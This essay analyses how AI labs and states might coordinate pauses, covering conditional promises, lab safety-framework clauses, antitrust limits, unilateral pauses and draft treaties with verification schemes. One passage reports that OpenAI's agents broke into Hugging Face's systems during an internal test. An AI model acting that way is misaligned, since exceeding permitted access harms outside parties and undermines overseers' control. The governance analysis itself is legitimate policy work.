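*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) proposes that parties agree before the game to give something up if they defect. In Fligler's example, two suspects agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years in prison. Neither then confesses, so neither serves the extra time. His general rule is to set the loss slightly above the largest temptation gap, which is 10 for the five developers. Cooperating is then the dominant choice for all of them. If the contract takes effect only when all five sign, then once four have signed, the fifth chooses between payoffs of 10 and 0, as with a participation threshold of five.

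Fligler insists that no player should receive what a defector forfeits. In one of his examples, three players get 7, 7 and 11 if they all cooperate. If the first player defects, the payoffs are 16, 5 and 3. A fine of 10, paid to the second player, would change these to 6, 15 and 3. But the second player could then offer the first 4 to defect, leaving them with 10 and 11. Both would be better off than if everyone had cooperated, at the third player's expense. Salizzoni and colleagues would allow the other players to share a forfeited deposit. Fligler's example is a reason for giving the money to an outside body instead.

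Someone still has to hold or destroy what the defector gives up. Companies can sign a contract and have a court enforce it. But Barrett notes that firms may be unable to negotiate openly where the law forbids them to cooperate. Competition law could create that difficulty for rivals that agree to slow down. States have no such court above them, so the nearest equivalent might be a deposit held by a trusted third country.

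#### Threats of sabotage

Sabotage can deny a defector what it hoped to gain. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, first through covert action and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. The threat applies even to states that never signed an agreement. It also avoids some of the difficulties of renegotiation, because a rival that fears domination has its own reasons to attack.

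Mistaken sabotage does much more harm than a mistaken fine. A state that wrongly suspects a violation could start a war by attacking, and one that expects to be attacked may hide its data centres or build them underground, which makes violations harder for everyone to detect. Sabotage also depends more on timing than any other penalty. A fine can follow years after a violation, but bombing a data centre achieves little once its owner has finished training the model and copied it elsewhere.

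## Companies that promise restraint on condition that rivals do the same

An AI company can make its own restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint, even though it cannot fine them. Such a commitment works much like a participation threshold, except that each company sets its own condition, and these conditions may be incompatible.

Anthropic came close to such a promise in a June 2026 essay on AI systems that might one day design their own successors. It wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, interprets this as a market leader publicly stating that it is prepared to halt its most lucrative work. Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, calls it rhetoric that requires no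 sacrifice, about an option the company is unlikely ever to use.

The five-developer example supports Marcus's point. A developer that keeps its promise when the other four hold back gives up 2. If it sees only a 5% chance that the others will ever hold back, its expected loss from the promise is 0.1, and a little good publicity may be worth more than that. A developer that intends to race can therefore make the same promise as one that wants to stop. Rivals can learn about a developer's intentions from its promise only if there is a real chance that they will meet the promise's condition.

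### What the promise has to specify

Anthropic's essay, as Felstead quotes it, says that a credible pause requires settling what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A company making its own conditional promise must also decide which rivals count and how many of them have to act.

A definition of "rival" can be too wide or too narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* describes a protest planned for March 2026, whose organisers wanted each company to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop too. Taken literally, that gives a veto to firms that will never come near the frontier. A laboratory that counted only its American competitors, however, could hold back while a Chinese developer caught up. Limiting rivals to developers "at or near the frontier" avoids both mistakes, but somebody still has to decide whether a developer four months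 behind is near.

The number of rivals that must join before a promise binds matters for the same reason that a participation threshold does. In the five-developer example, promises that require only two others can produce a group that gains nothing, promises that require three allow one developer to free-ride, and promises that require all four release everyone if a single developer refuses.

Evidence is harder to define than numbers, and errors accumulate. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance of a false alarm about each developer, and that one alarm ends the restraint. If a single judge monitors all five developers, the restraint has a 30% chance of lasting a year. If each developer independently judges the other four, the chance is below 1%. In practice the judgments would overlap, since developers would hear many of the same rumours, but a common judge would still be much better.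 If that judge's monthly false alarm rate fell to 0.5% per developer, the chance of lasting a year would rise to 74%.

A company that has stopped because its rivals promised to stop also needs to know how long it must wait for them to follow through and what would allow it to resume. Without a deadline, it either bears a growing loss or breaks its promise.

### How everyone can end up waiting

Suppose each of the five developers announces that it will stop training once the other four have stopped. All five may be sincere, and each would get 10 if they stopped together, but none stops because each is waiting for the others to stop first. Now suppose each announces that it will stop on 1 March if the other four have made the same promise by then. Once the fifth developer makes the promise, all five conditions are met. Developers can therefore start a pause by making their promises depend on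 rivals' promises, but not by making them depend on rivals having already stopped.

Most industry statements so far make restraint conditional on what rivals do. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally and that survival requires coordination, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the best-known call for a pause, asked all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

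Companies can also deadlock when their conditions don't match. Suppose one company will stop only if its main American rival and the leading Chinese developer do, while the American rival will stop only if Congress passes a law. Neither company can meet the other's condition by stopping. Even one developer stopping unconditionally may not break a deadlock. If there are five developers and each of the other four will stop only after everyone else has, none of them will follow.

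### Clauses in the companies' safety frameworks

The leading developers publish frameworks that describe the safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. Several clauses refer to rivals, but most of these allow the company to relax its safeguards.

| Text | Condition about rivals | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards |
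| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Anthropic need not pause |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not adopt them either |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project comes close to building general AI first | OpenAI stops competing and assists it |
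| Demis Hassabis's interview, January 2026 | Every company and every country would pause | He thinks he would advocate a pause |
| Anthropic's essay, June 2026 | Developers near the frontier verifiably slow down or pause | Anthropic expects to do the same |

OpenAI's April 2025 clause allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each would have to remain the safer of the two. However, the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards.

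The reasoning behind the clause is that one more reckless developer adds little to the danger when another has already created it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception for cases where a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes restraint depend on rivals' position rather than their behaviour. If two careful companies were level, such a rule would require neither to pause, even if each would gladly pause with the other. The median lead of a model lasts about seven weeks, so the condition for a pause may seldom hold. As Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten observed in March, the new policy also contains no explicit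 promise to pause if everyone else does.

Google DeepMind's framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. Whether DeepMind itself adopts them may depend on what the other developers do. The framework does not specify how many developers must act or who decides whether their measures are similar enough.

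A reciprocal strategy combines permission to relax when a rival defects with a promise to hold back when the rival does. A company with the permission cooperates by default, but one careless rival can release it. If a company instead promises to pause only when others pause, it races by default, and one holdout is enough to keep it racing. For training and development, which a pause would stop, companies have mostly written clauses that grant the permission and left the promise to interviews and essays.

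The most quoted interview is one Hassabis gave at Davos when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. In the transcript that Shapira reproduces in *Special Report*, a Bloomberg interviewer asks whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He answers that he thinks so, and adds that the coordination required is hard. The question leaves out everything that a conditional commitment has to settle, above all how he would know that the others would pause. Shapira also complains that one of Google DeepMind's policy staff later posted a meme mocking advocates of a pause, which left people unsure whether Hassabis had spoken for the company. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* reports that Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive, so even a firm personal promise might not have bound his successor.

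OpenAI's charter contains the most demanding promise of the six, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival project is safety-conscious and close enough to success.

### The July letter and the autumn essays

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement warning that AI might soon accelerate its own development beyond human control. It soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not call for a slowdown or commit to anything themselves.

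The letter is still relevant to the problem of waiting. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In an assurance game, a company that wants to stop alongside the others benefits from learning that they want the same. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta signed it, but xAI was conspicuously absent.

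People who signed the same text still disagreed a good deal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. In a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

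Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive separated what his company would do alone from what it would do only with others. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its training and report incidents. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic took only the first step unilaterally. This is a sensible first step because a later conditional promise would need a common judge, and evaluators inside each company provide one.

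Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also quickly endorsed the Anthropic CEO's call, but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did only that, the most dangerous work, in which AI systems improve their successors, would continue inside the laboratories, where rivals cannot see it.

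Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Hassabis among the supporters. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Romero thinks that only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now lead the field and the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Meta's reluctance and Musk's doubts matter less. In the five-developer example, cooperation between just two developers benefits both if the defectors take nothing from them, and in a two-company pact each company has only the other's condition to meet. Few other observers would be as sure that the followers pose no threat.

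By December 2026 the steps that awaited nobody had gone furthest.

| Step | Does it depend on others? | Position late in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | No | At work, with less than full access |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | No, though OpenAI followed Anthropic | Promised in September; access also less than full |
| Agreed limits on the pace of progress | Yes, and partly on government support | Still a proposal |
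| Coordination with China | Yes | A hotline for reporting incidents |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement, and described first steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards it. In his commentary on Part 2, Mowshowitz finds that the laboratories are letting evaluators in but not giving them what employees would have, partly to protect intellectual property. There is also some doubt about the evaluators' independence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

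Amodei defends acting first by arguing that good practices spread. He writes that other companies become much more interested in a practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators too is consistent with that. But admitting evaluators does little to weaken a company's position in the race, and a practice that helps recruitment may partly make up for any disadvantage. Slower development would put a company at a much greater disadvantage, so the example is weak evidence of whether rivals would match a slowdown.

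The sequel also makes it harder to know what Anthropic is offering. Amodei again rejects a pause, whereas the June essay said that Anthropic would expect to join one. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. In the notation of the five-developer example, the question is whether Anthropic thinks C(4) is higher than D(0). If it does not, no assurance about its rivals would persuade it to pause, although it might still join a slowdown.

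### The antitrust obstacle

Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause closely resembles such an agreement.

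The companies' legal risk depends on the form of the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others. They then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor fall between the two, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

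The law discourages the features that make a conditional promise believable, because commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection all help to prove that the companies have an agreement. A company can safely make a vague statement of willingness, but a precise promise that names who will judge whether the condition has been met may be used as evidence in court.

A defence based on safety might fail too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple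 damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government is lenient.

The game helps explain the courts' suspicion. Firms that could fix prices are also in an N-person Prisoner's Dilemma, because all would profit if everyone kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the rest. Antitrust law deliberately keeps them in the outcome that is worse for them because it benefits their customers. A pause among AI companies has the same structure, except that outsiders might gain from the firms' cooperation. A court that looks only at the firms' payoffs cannot tell the two cases apart. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals should be classed with cartels because they would burden new competitors more than Anthropic.

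Legal uncertainty already affects much milder cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial joint testing.

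New antitrust guidance would help with the mild cases. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposed that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. For a pause, the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at stated capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Companies would also no longer wait for one another, since none would have to act first. Felstead considers such a law the least likely solution in the near term.

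### The dispute over stopping alone

If conditional promises leave everyone waiting, one company could stop on its own. Scott Alexander argued against this in *Against SURA* in the autumn of 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", his name for the view that companies, their employees and countries must stop building dangerous AI whether or not others do.

In a reply, Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition and summarises his case. "Plan A" is a global pause, which Alexander supports. "Plan C" is everything else, and in its main form the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make their systems safe. Alexander thinks that Plan A will probably fail, that many good futures will come through Plan C, and that less careful companies will build the technology if the companies and employees most worried about safety have already left the field. He also thinks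 that stopping alone may make a global pause less likely.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander has attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company stops its large training runs, or all capabilities research, and moves the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. The company defines the pause itself, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. If others don't follow, it resumes training.

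The five-developer example shows how much the end date matters. Suppose all five are racing and one pauses, and the other four will either join it permanently or never join. If they join, they do so when a fixed-length pause ends, or after one round of a pause with no end date. The table shows how likely they must be to join for the lone pause to be worthwhile, assuming a discount factor of 0.9.

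| Length of the lone pause | No catastrophe term (x = 0) | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 11% | 2% |
| Three rounds | 37% | 5% |
| No end | 56% | 14% |

A developer that stops alone loses 10 a round when x is 0, so it needs good odds that others will follow unless the trial is short. When x is 5, it loses only 5 a round by stopping and has much more to gain if everyone stops. These figures hold only if the others would keep the restraint once they joined, and if at least one of them would follow a single company. If every rival insists on seeing all the others stop first, there is no chance that any will follow, and stopping alone isn't worthwhile however short the pause.

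OpenAI has already carried out a limited pause, though for a different purpose. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in part of its training that summer. The company stopped to fix its own safeguards, so the episode provides little evidence about whether rivals would join a pause if invited. It does show that a leading developer can interrupt some of its work for two weeks without waiting for others.

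Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is always easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. A company that makes a conditional promise must agree to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, interpreted using game theory, and companies rarely act on such evidence. His own plan, a limited pause, has the same difficulty, because the company must judge whether others have followed before it resumes. But unclear evidence keeps a company racing under a conditional promise, whereas under a limited pause it is more likely to make the company wait a little longer, unless the pause has a fixed end date.

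Mowshowitz grants that a global pause may well not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he disagrees about what it implies for particular actions. Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped for good, but one resignation or partial stop might help both plans by alerting governments and the public. He also objects morally to the idea that building something that might kill everyone is acceptable because somebody else would build it anyway. For a person who holds that objection strictly, no estimate of rivals' behaviour would change the conclusion.

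In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C, as a general rule, amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for building AI first, since in both the good side accelerates to stay ahead of the bad one. The problem is that every company may consider itself the careful one. All five developers in the example would then race on Alexander's advice, although at most one of them could be the most careful.

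Much of the remaining disagreement is about probabilities, especially how well Plan C would go. Suppose a general pause gives humanity a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and has a 5% chance of happening if the careful company keeps racing. An optimist puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 75% if that company leads, 65% if it leaves the race for good, and 73% if it tries a limited pause that fails. A pessimist puts these at 30%, 25% and 29%. The next table shows how likely stopping must be to produce a general pause before it is the better choice.

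| Decision | Optimist about Plan C | Pessimist about Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 37% | 12% |
| Limited pause | 14% | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, but the optimist's 75% is close to Alexander's view. He puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and has suggested that a very good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Alexander it was extremely wild to expect one side to solve the problem alone with a six-to-twelve-month lead. Mowshowitz is unsure but thinks Plan C could easily have a chance of failure above 90%. An optimist needs strong evidence that rivals would follow before giving up a careful company's lead, whereas a pessimist gives up little by stopping, because that lead was unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. Both should find a limited pause easier to accept than a permanent one, which supports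 Irving's view, provided the company loses only a little of its lead.

### A pledge by individual researchers

Researchers face the same problem as their employers. A researcher who resigns alone gives up a salary and shares, and the company hires a replacement. A proposal of May 2026 would apply a participation threshold to researchers, through a pledge that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. If the pledge were to stop working on more capable models, a researcher could sign early without having to leave a job unless enough others signed too.

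A conditional pledge to resign would answer part of Alexander's objection to resignations. When worried employees leave one at a time, the company becomes less cautious but doesn't slow down. Under a conditional pledge, they stay until enough of them would leave together to make a difference. However, a good part of that group would have to be hard to replace, so a simple count of signatures would be a poor threshold.

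The July letter gives a rough idea of how many staff might sign a pledge to stop work. About 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter, which required nothing of them, and presumably fewer would sign the pledge. Employers could also see who had signed the pledge and move or dismiss them before it took effect. A neutral party could prevent that by keeping the names secret until the threshold was reached, but researchers would then have to trust its count.

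## Thresholds and enforcement in proposed agreements between states

Unlike companies and their employees, a government can set one limit for every developer in its territory, which removes the antitrust problem, and it can stop chip makers from supplying developers abroad. But it has no authority over other governments, so a treaty depends on what its members will do to a state that cheats, leaves or never joins.

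### What governments have agreed so far

None of the main agreements in place by the end of 2026 limits how anyone trains AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* lists the European Union, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada among its signatories. China took no part in the negotiations.

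The convention's participation threshold is low. Under Article 30, it enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Five states with no frontier developers could meet that condition. The low threshold does little harm, because a state can protect its citizens from misuse of AI by its own police without its neighbours doing the same.

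Parties to the convention must ensure that public bodies, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules or take its own measures. The convention exempts national defence, activities that protect national security, and most research and development on systems not yet in use. The research and development exemption would normally cover training a frontier model. Parties report to a conference that cannot fine them, and can leave the convention on about three months' notice.

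The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has gained signatures faster than ratifications. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* notes that the Council of the EU still had to give final approval. North Macedonia has signed, and Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that a legal analysis would come before ratification.

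The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks its promises or leaves faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies promised outside audits and better internal controls, but did not promise to slow down. The auditors could still be useful to a later agreement on pace.

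The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The talks do not oblige either country to restrain its developers, but they could prevent some false alarms, since a government that sees signs of a race can ask about them before it responds.

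### Three proposals for a halt or a slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that AI will destroy humanity, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades.

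Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A third, multi-sovereign proposal would create an international body to control most of the computing power used for frontier AI.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | International computing body |
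|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join first | In effect, the United States and China | The United States and China | Any willing group, perhaps a few European states |
| What members give up | Large training runs, some AI research and unmonitored chip clusters | Secrecy about frontier development and sole control of new data centres | Frontier development outside the body's facilities |
| What outsiders face | Denial of chips, then sanctions, then sabotage | Pressure to join if they have a major AI programme or part of the chip supply | Warnings, then pressure that could end in missile strikes |
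| What happens if a member leaves | It has a year to help neutralise its chips | Its rival can destroy the computing power added since the deal | Other members can switch off or attack its data centres |

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit and released many of them openly.

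Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach the limit, using the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

| H100 chips in the cluster | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
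|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in under two weeks, and inspectors might not find the cluster. But the limit is deliberately low. The same cluster would take more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is closer to the scale of the largest models of 2025.

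Better algorithms would shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 41 in five. In six years it would need 14, fewer than the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient, though Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea.

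In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China makes decisions. The council must approve challenge inspections, which are searches of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, by consensus. Read literally, this lets either country veto a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The draft partly compensates for the veto by forbidding members to obstruct each other's satellites and other surveillance, and by permanently stationing inspectors in declared facilities, though a cheat would most likely use an undeclared one.

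The draft is designed to attract other countries as members. In a later post, MIRI proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters for safe uses, with technical help and lower costs for poorer countries. Non-members could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members might ban imports of their AI services. If a non-member still moved towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then attack its computers, and then seize or disable its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* argues that alarmed states might use force anyway, and that an agreed procedure gives them alternatives.

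These measures reduce the temptation gap for countries that depend on imported chips. They reduce it much less for the United States and China, the two countries whose defection would matter most. The main deterrent for either is the prospect that the other would start racing again.

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a member that withdraws must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and it can still face sabotage if it pursues superintelligence afterwards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and lets the departing state keep what it has built. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. MIRI's rule would discourage states from leaving just because they found the agreement burdensome. A state that wanted to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first, but other members could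 at least treat its refusal as a warning.

The draft also restricts sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips, even between members. Chips become obsolete within a few years, but a country could join, build a chip industry with equipment from other members, and then withdraw.

### Plan A

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check those companies' work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe, without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Development would continue, but several companies in several countries would reach similar levels so that no project gained an overwhelming lead.

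If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the computing power they had added since it began. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each side could destroy the other's without causing casualties or a world war.

The data centres would serve as a deposit that a defector forfeits, but the deposit starts small. If each side's computing power doubles every year and all its old chips keep working, new chips make up half the total after one year, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three. A state therefore loses least by defecting early, when the two sides have had the least time to build trust. A side with more old chips than its rival might also use the kill switch as a weapon, ending the deal because destroying all the new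 chips would put it ahead.

Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise Plan A, report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1% is not trivial, at 100,000 H100s for every ten million in the world, but it would be spread over many places. The initial verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

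Rodriguez and Cox also argue that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is true only if the open projects keep improving. Under a halt like MIRI's, they would stop improving, so even a slow covert project would eventually overtake them. A slowdown can therefore tolerate a little cheating better than a halt can, but it also lets the open projects continue towards dangerous AI.

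### An international body that controls computing power

The third proposal would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few monitored facilities and ban frontier research elsewhere. The facilities would be run by a strong executive modelled on the one that six countries created in 1952 to manage their coal and steel industries jointly. The body would develop AI for its members, who would use it for approved purposes on monitored chips. Each member's share of computing power would depend partly on its population and needs.

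A minority of members could stop a dangerous project. In the proposal's illustration, about 30% of members could switch off a facility remotely. As a last resort, a single state could bomb it, so the facilities would be far from cities.

A low voting threshold makes it more likely that enough members will recognise a real violation. Suppose there are 20 members and each independently has an even chance of recognising one. At least six, the required 30%, would do so 98% of the time, but a majority of eleven would do so only 41% of the time. If each member also had an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm, at least six would raise one together about 1% of the time. In practice this would happen more often, because allied governments share intelligence and tend to make the same mistakes.

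The same rule gives the United States and China a strong reason not to join, because a group of countries with few chips could shut down American and Chinese data centres. The proposal relies on other states to pressure them into it. European governments would announce, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they regarded as a threat, then respond to it with market restrictions at first and possibly missile strikes later. A threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, and carrying it out could start a war.

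### A US-China core or a wide membership

The strongest argument for starting with the United States and China is that they have nearly all the means to build frontier systems. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. An agreement among all other countries would therefore leave about 90% of that computing power unrestrained.

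An agreement between just two countries can also benefit both, as long as nobody else can build the same systems. The next table uses the benefit, cost and exposure loss from the five-developer example. It shows what the United States and China would each get by cooperating as other states became able to train frontier models.

| Other states able to train frontier models | Payoff if they all stay out | Payoff if they all join |
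|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | 7 |
| 3 | −5 | 10 |

Each party would get a payoff of 0 if everyone defected, so a single capable outsider would make the agreement worse than having none. The two founders must bring in the next developer, or stop it, before it catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. The founders could extend that time by controlling the chip supply and slowing the spread of better algorithms.

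The United States and China do not control the chip supply by themselves. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Two South Korean companies and one American one dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. The Netherlands and South Korea would therefore contribute far more to an agreement than many larger countries.

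Taiwan is harder to include because China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without signing, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The argument for starting with a wide membership is that the United States and China may never agree. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that both have chosen national advantage over cooperation, and that building safety frameworks now falls to middle powers in Europe and Asia, along with Canada and Australia.

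One plan for such countries proposes an agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders, and would jointly escalate to sanctions and embargoes if an outsider crossed an agreed line. Together, the EU and India could meet both conditions with at most a tenth of the world's AI computing power, because the threshold measures members' ability to punish others rather than how much dangerous development they would give up.

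The plan has a free-rider problem of its own. The United States could threaten members one at a time, and each would prefer the others to bear the retaliation. The participation threshold protects signatories only until the agreement takes effect. After that, members would need a way to share the losses or to punish those that gave in.

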